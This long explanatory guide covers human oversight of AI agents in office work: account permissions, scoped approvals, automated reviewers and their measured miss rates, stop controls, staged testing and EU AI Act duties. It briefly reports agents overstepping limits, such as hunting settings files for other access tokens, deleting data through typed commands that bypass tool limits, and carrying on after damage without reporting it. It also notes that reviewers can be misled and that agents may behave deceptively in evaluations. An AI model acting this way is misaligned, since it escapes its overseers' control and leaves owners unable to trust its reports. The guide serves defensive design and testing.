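| Log | It shows which account deleted which record, and when | It prevents nothing, but people need it to repair the damage |
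| Stop control | It prevents the next deletion | The first one, which takes a moment |

An action that is easy to reverse, such as archiving a message, doesn't need all eight.

### What the agent's account can do

The first layer is the account's permissions, which are among the easiest controls to set up. An administrator can let an account read and update customer records without letting it delete them, and Gmail's API has separate permissions for reading and sending mail. The target system checks these permissions, so they still apply if the harness has a fault or somebody loads a bad skill.

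The agent should have its own account rather than use the shift lead's. The company can then tell from the log whether she or the agent changed a record, and can block the agent without locking her out. If any employee can give tasks to an agent that can read personnel files, someone could use it to look up a salary they aren't allowed to see. The system should therefore allow an action only if both the agent and the employee who asked for it have permission.

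Permissions are often too coarse to stop a mistake. An agent that is allowed to update records can blank every field in one, which does about as much harm as deleting it. Many databases can limit an account to particular columns, so a company could let the agent change addresses but not bank account numbers. The agent could still change the wrong customer's address.

An account with narrow permissions also fails to restrain an agent that can find a more powerful one, as PocketOS's agent did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an internal incident in which an agent, after a login error, began searching settings files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. The computer an agent runs on should therefore hold no credentials except the agent's own.

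### How a rule recognises an action

A standing rule such as "never delete" has to be attached to particular tool calls. For a dozen tools, the records owner can write a list by hand. For hundreds of tools from different suppliers, software could sort them, and Yan built and tested a program for this alongside the experiment on everyday tasks. It sits between the agent and the tools and works as follows:

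1. When a server publishes its tools, a language model reads each tool's name, description and input schema. It labels what the tool can do (such as delete, send or spend), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.
2. The program stores the labels. When the agent calls a tool, the program looks up the user's rules for those labels.
3. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins. If no rule applies, or the model wasn't confident about a label, the program asks the user.

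Three people independently labelled 120 tools, including many that were ambiguous or high-stakes. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. It agreed with the people on a tool's main action in 90.0% of the tests, but on the full set of actions in only 69.0%. The lower figure matters for enforcement because if a tool can both edit and delete records, and the model labels it only as editing, a rule against deletion won't apply to it.

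Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain labels reduced the share of missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts to 7%. Asking didn't help more because the model was confident about most of its mistakes, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them received different action labels from one run to the next.

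These results come from honest tool descriptions, and a malicious supplier could write a misleading one. The labels also describe the tool rather than the particular call, so deleting one duplicate and emptying the database get the same label. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It could save the records owner work by proposing labels, as long as she checks them before the agent uses the tools.

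Rules fail in a similar way when an agent can write its own commands. A harness may block the built-in delete function while the agent can still delete the same file with a typed command or a short program. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which typed commands got around the limits on built-in tools, and 52 in which a filter that checked a command's wording failed to detect its effect. In the office example, a rule against "delete_record" won't stop the agent from deleting records if it also has a general tool for running database queries. The company should remove the general tool or rely on the permissions of the agent's database account.

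### How far one approval reaches

Many harnesses offer the choices "allow once" and "always allow". If the shift lead chooses "always allow" when the agent asks to email a price list to a customer, she may also be allowing it to email any other file to anybody. People also write broad rules themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had created rules that allow certain commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those rules were broad enough to let almost any program run.

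ConLeash, which Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, presented in May, limits what an earlier approval covers. It describes each tool call by four properties: where the data comes from ($c_1$), where it goes ($c_2$), whether it is sensitive ($c_3$), and what the call does, such as read, write or delete ($c_4$). An approval sets a boundary for each property, $b_1$ to $b_4$, and a new call runs without a prompt only if it stays within all four:

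$$c_k \preceq b_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means "no wider than". For example, a single file is no wider than the folder that contains it. When the agent wants to search the sales folder for a price, the shift lead can allow access to just the file it needs or to the whole folder. If the agent later uses the same tool to search the personnel folder, ConLeash asks for her permission again.

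The system also tracks sensitive data from step to step, so a compressed copy of a personnel file still counts as sensitive. Users can add prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending a certain folder's files outside the company, and no later approval overrides them.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. In 291 of these calls, the agent went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%), "Always allow" caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer, caught six. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its own definition of a boundary to decide which calls crossed one. They also point out that auto mode is designed for a different purpose, to judge whether an action is dangerous in itself. For example, deleting a folder can be routine work and still go beyond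 the one project the user had in mind.

Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and ordinary prompts, with three tasks on each:

| Measure | ConLeash | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in which people chose "always allow" | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| What "always allow" covered | Calls within the chosen boundary | Every call to the tool |
| Median confidence in the scope of permissions, out of 5 | 5 | 3 |

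Under ConLeash, earlier approvals covered 41.9% of tool calls, so people weren't prompted for those, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. Before the study, 13 had said they chose "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. ConLeash makes that habit less dangerous because a later call outside the boundary triggers a new prompt. The results don't show that people then refuse more harmful actions. In Yan's experiment, people approved most of the overreaching actions that their own rules sent back to them.

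ConLeash applies its rules consistently, but a language model first has to describe each call correctly. The rule language is also limited. For example, it couldn't express a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events because it couldn't distinguish internal from external email domains. A company that wanted this rule would have to set it in the calendar system.

### How automated reviewers work

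Standing rules can't anticipate every case, and people tire of approval prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each offer a model that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them within the current project need no review. For other actions, the process Anthropic described in March runs as follows:

1. A model gives a quick answer, to block or to allow, with instructions to block when in doubt.
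2. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons it through.
3. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and has to look for a safer way.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and hands the decision to a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and the network. A reviewer called Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent then found a safer way in four of the refused cases and asked the user in the other three.

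The two reviewers receive different information. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and instructions in a stranger's email can't reach the reviewer. A separate check looks for such instructions in what the agent reads. According to OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*, its reviewer's input includes relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages.

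Suppose the records owner has asked the agent to delete the account of the customer who wrote in, and the agent's search returns two customers. A reviewer like Anthropic's would receive the request and a call to delete record 4418, but not the search results. Anthropic gives a similar example in which a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name. Auto mode is meant to block that because the user never specified which job. A reviewer like OpenAI's could detect the second customer in the search results, but it would also read whatever a stranger had put in an email. The harness could avoid both problems by counting the matches itself and giving the reviewer only the number. Anthropic has since taken a similar step for code by giving its reviewer facts such as whether the destination of an upload is public.

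### What the developers measured

Both companies have tested how often their reviewers let harmful actions through (missed stops) or block proper ones (false stops).

| Reviewer and date of results | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% false stops |
| | 52 real actions in which the agent went too far | 17% missed stops |
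| | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed stops |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% missed stops |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI staff had approved | 0.9% false stops |
| | Artificial cases in which the agent went too far | 9.7% missed stops |
| | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% missed stops |

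The percentages don't show which product is safer, because the test sets differ. Even the false-stop rates aren't comparable, since Codex's rate covers only the small share of actions that needed to leave the sandbox. That rate is also accurate only if staff were right to approve those actions.

The 52 real cases are probably the most relevant to overreach, but they are a small sample. The reviewer let about nine through, so the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which didn't give it permission to overwrite the PR's history. An instruction to "clear the backlog" in a mailbox is similarly unclear about which actions the user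 has agreed to.

Anthropic could have caught more of the 52 cases by accepting more false stops. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second check cut false stops to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. That may be a sensible balance for edits that a programmer can reverse. For deleting customer records, which the agent should rarely request, a company could reasonably use the stricter first check alone.

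Auto mode's reviewer does much worse on harder tests. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went too far (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 proper ones. This account is second-hand and the test was designed to find the reviewer's weak points, so the 81% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in daily use. The result suggests that the reviewer struggles most when permitted and forbidden targets look alike, such as two customers with the same name.

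### Automated reviewers compared with people

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, which brings automated review closer to ordinary office work. The company justified the first change with a study of 1,053 paid software testers, in which researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through a session with a clearly dangerous command.

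The testers blocked the commands in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked them in 937 (89%). The testers did worse as the session went on, blocking about 17% of the commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Requiring both auto mode's reviewer and a person to agree would hardly have helped here. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. They also seemed to miss many of the same commands, which makes a second layer less useful. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

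The testers were not working on their own projects and nothing they owned was at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also sells the product it tested. Still, the result agrees with other evidence that people stop reading repeated prompts. People who approved each action in Yan's experiment did much better, perhaps because they read a few plain descriptions of everyday actions instead of many technical commands. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people probably review a few clear requests better than many obscure ones.

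Anthropic's usage data point the same way. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to allow a single action, but 39% of the plans that the agent asks them to approve. (A user may reject a plan simply to improve it.)

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. This difference is hard to interpret because users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

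Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without a reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which leaves little for auto mode to improve. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

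Neither developer claims that its reviewer is foolproof. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it does not review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### Approvals that don't control the action

Human approval can fail even when the reviewer is attentive. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 80 involved automatic approval, mostly because users had switched the prompts off. Another 31 involved a prompt that didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

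An approval prompt in an office system can name the command, as in "Run delete_record on 4418?", without showing the records owner whose record would be deleted. The owner needs to see the customer's name, town, open orders and last contact. The harness should fetch these details from the database, because if the agent has chosen the wrong record, its own description would repeat the mistake.

The action that runs can also differ from the one the person approved. Someone may edit the file between the approval and the run, or the agent may write the request again with a different record number. A few precautions prevent this:

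- The harness saves the exact call that the person approved and sends that saved copy, so the model doesn't write it a second time.
- The approval includes the version number of the record on the screen. The database carries out the deletion only if the record still has that number.
- The approval expires after one use.

OpenAI's procedure for overruling Auto-review is similarly narrow. The user's approval covers one retry of the exact action that Auto-review refused. Auto-review still checks the retry and may refuse it again if the company's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

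### Reviewing effects and undoing them

Another way to avoid obscure prompts is to let the agent work on changes that don't yet count. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area. It works in three ways:

- **Review at the end:** the user sees which files the agent created, changed or deleted, and then accepts or discards the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.
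- **Undo along the way:** the system saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and go back.
- **Prompts for sensitive files:** nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so the system asks first.

The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks in which a command had a harmful side effect that the agent didn't expect. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task, but the changes were still pending the user's decision. Agents succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as without the system, and needed less from the user.

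A customer database could work the same way. The agent would prepare its changes during the morning, and the records owner would see a list of old and new values before any change took effect. This would suit corrections that can wait until noon, but not a delivery address that a customer needs changed within the hour. It also can't recall an email once it has been sent.

Where changes take effect immediately, the company needs a recycle bin that the agent can't empty. Jarmak recommends keeping recovery data out of reach of whatever might destroy the original, so the agent's account should have no access to the backups. Recovery often fails without such preparation. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell what happened afterwards, at least some data was permanently lost or irreversibly leaked.

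The log needs the same protection. The harness and the database should write it, and the agent's account shouldn't be able to change it. The agent's own report can't replace the log, because in 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

### A stop that works outside the conversation

Yue's messages couldn't stop her agent, but ending its processes did. A stop control for the mailbox agent has to do several things, since each leaves something running:

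1. The harness stops passing on tool calls. Programs that the agent has already started may continue.
2. The harness ends those programs, along with any other agents that this one has put to work. Emails and record changes may still be waiting in a queue.
3. The mail server and the database cancel whatever is waiting, including address changes in their ten-minute delay.
4. An administrator withdraws the agent's access tokens, in case something has escaped the first three steps. Some services accept a token until it expires, so short-lived tokens make this step more effective.

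A single button can trigger the first three steps, and the shift lead can press it without asking anyone. It should pause the agent and keep its work, so that she never has to hesitate because stopping is complicated or hard to reverse.

The harness can also stop the agent automatically. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. An office harness could set similar limits on refused calls and on the number of records changed in an hour. Such limits act faster than a person, but they count only what the other layers detect, and an agent that wrongly changes one address a day would never reach them.

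Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause new problems. If the agent has corrected 17 of 40 customer records, or deleted an old record before creating its replacement, somebody has to decide whether to finish the job or undo it. The log should list which changes took effect, which the harness cancelled and which have an unknown result. The agent shouldn't resume until a person has determined the unknown results, because repeating a refund that went through would pay the customer twice.

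## How is a protocol tested before and after an agent goes live?

To find out whether a stop button or an approval screen works, the company has to make something go wrong on purpose and see what happens. It should also test the parts together, because an action can go unchecked even when each part works on its own. Zhu and Cai attribute any result to the whole system, meaning the model, the harness, the environment and whoever delegates the work. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle unclear requests, accordingly compares agents across both models and harnesses. For the mailbox, the system under test is the agent, the harness, the people who review its actions, and the mail server and database.

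Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, show how much a test of one part can miss. Theirs is the outside test in which Claude Code's auto mode let 81% of harmful actions through. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for software operations work, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The requests range from exact to vague, and the system also holds similar jobs or files that the agent must leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

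| Actions | Harmful actions stopped | Proper actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 |
| The 160 that the automated reviewer checked | 27 of 91 | 22 of 69 |
| The 93 file edits that auto mode allows without review | 0 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often instead edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items. These edits account for 51 of the 115 missed stops, and a test of the automated reviewer alone would have left them out. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 29.7% without a gate.

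The benchmark covers one agent model, and a second model judged whether each action was harmful. A person rechecked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. The test had no human reviewer, so it can't show how a person would handle flagged actions. Its method also applies in an office. A company should count missed stops from changes in the database, because the gate's log contains only the actions that reached the gate.

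### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what a company needs to know. The examples are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stops | Harmful actions that ran, divided by harmful actions attempted | 4 of 10 wrong replies went out: 40% |
| False stops | Proper actions refused or held past the time limit, divided by proper actions attempted | 9 of 290 correct replies: 3% |
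| Time to detection | From the first wrong action until a person or a program notices | 20 minutes |
| Time to a complete stop | From detection until the last effect in the mail server or database | 3 minutes |
| Damage recovered | Wrong changes put right, divided by wrong changes made | 85 of 92 records: 92% |
| Reviewer workload | Requests and minutes of review per hour | 20 requests, 40 minutes |

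Missed and false stops need to be reported together, because a reviewer who refuses every action will have no missed stops. The time taken to notice a mistake and the time taken to stop the agent determine how far the mistake spreads. If an agent wrongly changes four records a minute, and people take 20 minutes to notice and another three to stop it, it damages 92 records, 12 of them after the mistake was noticed. Stopping time has to be measured until the queue is empty. A typical detection time of 20 minutes can also hide a much worse case, such as a mistake at night that took nine hours to find.

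When a company calculates the share of damage it recovered, the total should include damage that cannot be repaired. If the agent sent one customer's invoice to another, the company counts that as unrecovered even if the recipient promises to delete it.

### What a run of clean trials proves

The most serious failures should be rare, so a test may well find none. Suppose the chance of a missed stop is $p$ in each trial. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

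$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials with no missed stops, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%, so the result is still compatible with 10 missed stops in 1,000 gated actions. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no misses. If the agent proposes five deletions a week, even 300 trials would take more than a year of ordinary work.

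Ordinary work is also a poor test of the reviewer because it contains few errors. If 2% of the agent's actions are wrong, 300 actions contain about six wrong ones. A reviewer who catches all six could plausibly still miss up to 39% of wrong actions in the long run. In a similar example from Jarmak, a natural sample of 100 items holds only two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Testers can get a better measurement by seeding errors, which means planting wrong actions on purpose and counting how many get through. If the reviewer caught all of 300 seeded errors, that upper limit would fall to 1%, provided the seeded errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

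The formula also requires independent trials. In a prompt-injection test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models, but the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Willison wanted more independent confirmation. The limit would be 0.4% for 720 independent trials, but if repeated attempts at the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 trials, which would give a limit of about 4%. Similarly, 40 drafts based on the same wrong price list are closer to one trial than to 40.

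Trials show how an agent behaves only under the conditions tested, so trials on a small inbox don't count as trials on a large one. A small inbox may never trigger compaction, the suspected cause of the inbox deletion. Searches return one page of results instead of fifty, and a careless bulk command can delete fewer emails.

Some problems also grow faster than the data. If any two customers have a 1 in 50,000 chance of sharing a name, a test database of 200 customers will probably contain no such pair (the expected number is 0.4), while a full database of 20,000 would contain about 4,000. An agent could pass every trial on the small database without ever having to choose between two customers with the same name.

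### Five stages for the mailbox agent

The company can first test the agent where mistakes do no harm and give it real authority only later. At every stage, it should introduce deliberate errors to see whether they are caught, and practise stopping the agent, because the agent's permissions and the people involved change from stage to stage.

| Stage | What the agent does | A seeded error | Rehearsing the stop |
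|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Proposes actions for old messages, using the records as they stood then | A message whose sender shares a name with another customer | Halt a run partway and check that no further tool calls follow |
| Full-size copy | Acts on a copy of the mailbox and database; outgoing mail goes to a holding folder | An out-of-date price list | Stop a bulk change while some items are still in the queue |
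| Shadow running | Proposes actions on live mail; people do the work | A draft that quotes another customer's invoice | Withdraw the agent's tokens and check that it can't open new mail |
| Limited live use | Acts for one product line, with approval for every reply and record change | A wrong draft that the harness won't send even if the reviewer approves it | Stop the agent from a phone in the evening |
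| Wider authority | Takes one more kind of action without approval | A wrong action of the new kind, which the harness blocks at the last step | Stop the agent without warning on a busy day |

**Replay** is easy to run, and the company can repeat it after every change. But the recorded messages don't change in response to the agent, so once it does something the employee didn't do, the customer's next message no longer fits. The employee may also have been wrong, so somebody has to judge the cases where the agent and the employee differ.

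Tests that could cause damage belong in the **full-size copy** of the live system. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies written with the consulting firm Capgemini, recommends a test environment that mirrors the live one but prevents irreversible actions. It also recommends testing with ambiguous requests, failing tools and attacks, and rehearsing alerts, escalation and rollback from start to finish. A mailbox copy contains real customers' details, so it needs the same protection as the original. If the company replaces the customers' names, it has to preserve any duplicates among them.

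The test should stop the agent at several awkward moments, as Jarmak suggests for tests of recovery. The worst is after the mail server has sent a reply but before the harness has recorded it, because an agent that resumes from the harness's log will send the reply again. Jarmak also warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while relying on credentials that an incident would compromise. The records owner should therefore restore the copy with an account that the agent's tokens can't access.

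**Shadow running** measures how often the agent is wrong on today's mail, but not how many errors a reviewer would catch, because people are still doing the work themselves. It helps if they write their own answer before they see the agent's, because a fluent draft may influence them. The World Economic Forum asks companies to allow for agents that behave deceptively during evaluation. Live mail helps with this because real messages make it harder for an agent to tell a test from ordinary work.

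**Limited live use** is the first stage at which a reviewer's approval has consequences. The team should know that the harness plants wrong drafts, but not when. The harness gives each planted draft a mark the reviewer can't see and blocks it from being sent. Planted drafts have to be rare, because a reviewer who finds an error every ten minutes will be more alert than usual.

Organisations should **widen an agent's authority** one kind of action at a time. In Jarmak's scheme, evidence about one class of action doesn't transfer to another, so an agent that has correctly archived a thousand messages hasn't shown that it can handle refunds. Some actions always require approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system for scientific computing with three similar levels: the agent proposes and the user acts, the agent acts with approval for riskier steps, or the agent acts alone.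 At the middle level, which is the default, submitting a computing job always needs approval, and so does writing to files outside the user's project, since the agent could otherwise change its own permissions.

### When records change during the task

Nobody else is working in a frozen copy, a weakness it shares with replay. In a live office, a colleague may correct a record while the agent is still drafting. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated office. The agent saw a value, the software changed it without notice, and the agent then had to act.

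In one task, the agent booked a clinic appointment after the session had moved to another location. In the other, it approved an insurance claim after the policy's limit had changed. The right amount to approve was the claim minus the deductible, capped at the current limit.

| Task and model | Nothing shown before the final step | Reminder with a link to the record | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
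| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 correct | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

The clinic result is the best supported, because the gap between the reminder and the current value remains significant after correction for all 12 of the paper's main tests. The gain for Sonnet 5 is not significant after that correction, and the gain for Gemini wasn't significant even before it.

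When nobody prompted it, Opus 5 looked the policy up again in all ten insurance runs but failed every clinic booking. The instructions may explain the difference, because only the insurance task mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval. A company that had tested Opus 5 only on claims would have concluded that it notices changes. For the mailbox, the result supports having the harness fetch the current record and show it to the agent just before it acts. A reminder to check seems much less effective, since the agent followed the link in only one of the 16 clinic runs with a reminder.

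EnvOS covers two tasks, with one run for each case and condition. The new value appeared on the agent's screen, not a reviewer's, so EnvOS did not test whether a shift lead who had already read the old address would notice the new one.

Kadu and colleagues also checked their own test and found 11 defects, seven of them after the faulty code had already scored a run. When another company's AI agent made 39 corrupted records of runs, their checks caught 25 and accepted 12 as clean, although the researchers dispute some of these cases. An office test that uses seeded errors can also be faulty, so before the company counts a missed stop against the shift lead, it should confirm that the wrong draft appeared on her screen.

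### Simulated users and busy reviewers

A company could save time by having a language model play the reviewer. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers compare simulated and real users. People or a language model worked with agents on travel plans, surveys of research papers and tables of data. The simulated user had information about the task that the agent lacked. The researchers measured whether the pair finished within a set number of steps, how good the result was, how evenly they shared the initiative, and how satisfied real users were.

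With simulated users, collaboration sometimes led to better results but fewer of them. When GPT-4o planned trips alone, it delivered 87% of the plans, which scored 0.59 on average. With a simulated user, it delivered 75%, which scored 0.64. Real users preferred the best collaborative agent's work to that of an agent working alone in 86% of comparisons for travel, 74% for data and 66% for research surveys. Even so, communication broke down in 65% of the real sessions, and the agent lost track of the situation in 40%. Those shares describe models from 2024 and have probably changed, but it is still a good idea to count unfinished work, because good questions don't help a customer who never gets a reply.

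Users in Collaborative Gym worked on a shared task, without an approval gate or a stream of actions to refuse. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) is closer to office work. It sets impossible tasks, unclear tasks and tasks that need confirmation in simulated email, notes and payment apps. In one, the user wants to send a workout note and the agent finds two. In another, the user wants an email forwarded to an address that doesn't exist. The test supplies the user's answers, so it can measure whether the agent asks the right question, but not whether a distracted person would answer it correctly.

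None of these tests includes a reviewer on her two-hundredth draft of the day, with 40 more waiting. This is the largest gap for anyone designing an approval gate, because reviewers miss many errors even in short experiments. A simulated reviewer can still be useful for testing the rest of the protocol. The company can have it approve every request, to see how much damage the other layers let through when the shift lead has stopped reading, or never answer, to see whether the time limits work.

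Measuring a reviewer's actual attention requires seeded errors spread over the whole working day. Two a day for 30 working days gives 60 errors. If the shift lead catches 36, her detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 71%. Sixty errors are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to compare every hour of the day. Comparing mornings with late afternoons, or quiet days with busy ones, is more realistic, and several reviewers' results can be pooled for this. The World Economic Forum also recommends regular exercises with cases whose right answer is known.

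The organisation should respond to these results by changing the workload before it criticises the reviewer. If she catches 70% of seeded errors in the morning and 35% after four o'clock, the first step should be to hold risky late-afternoon replies until the next morning.

### Tying authority to test results

Test results make a difference only if somebody has decided beforehand what they permit. The World Economic Forum proposes a written record for this, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow, so the same agent would need a second profile before it could handle suppliers' mail. It has seven sections:

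| Section | What it records | Possible entry for the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's task, its limits and its owner | Answers customer mail; doesn't negotiate prices |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, systems, kinds of data, jurisdictions | Shared mailbox and full customer database |
| C. Authority | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions | Archive freely; reply with approval; never delete a record |
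| D. Controls | How software enforces those limits | The agent's account has no permission to delete |
| E. Evidence and promotion gates | Results required for release and for more authority | 300 clean trials before standard confirmations go out without approval |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and changes | What happened in live use, and every new version | Seeded-error results; model and prompt versions |
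| G. Sign-offs | Who approved, and when they must review it | Records owner and risk owner; every three months |

The team completes the profile in three phases: design, preparation and live operation. It can't start the next phase until the required sections are complete and the named people have signed. For example, engineers must test pausing the agent, revoking its access and rolling back its work before release. A "promotion gate" then sets the evidence required before the agent gets more authority. This prevents a common problem in which someone quietly switches off the approvals after a pilot has gone well for a month.

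The guide leaves the thresholds to the company. The same test result can justify one action but not another. A 1% limit on missed stops is probably fine for a standard confirmation, where a mistake costs little. For a payment where a mistake would cost €500, the same limit allows an expected loss of up to €5 per action, more than the cost of a two-minute review.

The profile draws on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, so it reflects considered practice but does not prove that companies using it have fewer incidents. It could also become mere paperwork, which is why the guide calls for a technical control to enforce every limit.

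### When to test again

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. The World Economic Forum asks companies to link each result to a specific configuration, and to review the agent's authority after an incident, a drift in behaviour, a new tool or a wider scope. After a new model or a changed prompt, it asks the team only to assess whether the change affects the agent's authority, controls or required evidence. A stricter rule seems better for an agent that writes to customers. After either change, the agent would go back to asking for approval until it had passed the replay and full-size copy tests again. A new model may act differently on an instruction such as "clear the backlog", and a monitor like CURA would need a new alarm threshold.

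Updates to the harness also matter, even when the model stays the same. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode the built-in starting mode on every plan, whereas earlier versions had done so only on some plans. A company that relied on manual approval without setting it explicitly could have lost that control through a routine update. The first test after any update should therefore be to have the agent attempt a harmless action that the gate should hold for approval.

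The amount of retesting can depend on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or substantial prompt change | Replay and full-size copy, then a period of live use with approvals |
| New version of the harness | Gate and stop tests, then a short replay |
| New tool or kind of action | All five stages for that action |
| Much larger mailbox or database | Full-size copy |
| New reviewer or much heavier workload | Seeded errors in live use |
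| Harmful action that got through | Withdraw authority for that kind of action, then repeat the stage that should have caught the problem |

Small prompt edits are the hardest changes to control because staff make them often and each looks trivial. The company can keep a set of perhaps 200 past cases and automatically test the agent on them after every edit. It should add each new incident to the set and occasionally replace old cases, so that staff don't tune the prompt to handle only those cases.

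The company should withdraw an agent's authority at once, without a meeting, after failures such as a wrong deletion or a failed stop rehearsal. Every other live permission depends on somebody being able to halt the agent. The company can also set a minimum for reviewers' detection rates and act when results fall clearly below it, because one bad week with ten seeded errors may be chance. Withdrawing authority usually means moving back a stage, so that the agent still drafts replies but people send them. The company therefore needs enough staff who can still do the work by hand.

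When a company retires an agent, the World Economic Forum's guide recommends disabling its tools, removing its credentials and giving its tasks to named people or a successor. Somebody should then try the old token, because if it still opens the mailbox, the agent has access that nobody is supervising.

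## What do law and official guidance require of human oversight?

For most office agents, a company can choose its own tests and approval rules. The European Union's AI Act imposes human oversight duties only for systems classified as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The mailbox agent is probably not high-risk, but it could become high-risk if the company also used it to rank job applicants.

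### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider builds oversight measures into the system, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". For an agent that ranks applicants, these could mean the following:

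| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible meaning for a personnel manager |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it reads scanned CVs poorly, and she can see when it gives unusually many low scores |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She reads some applications before she sees the ranking |
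| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell whether a low score means a poor match or missing information |
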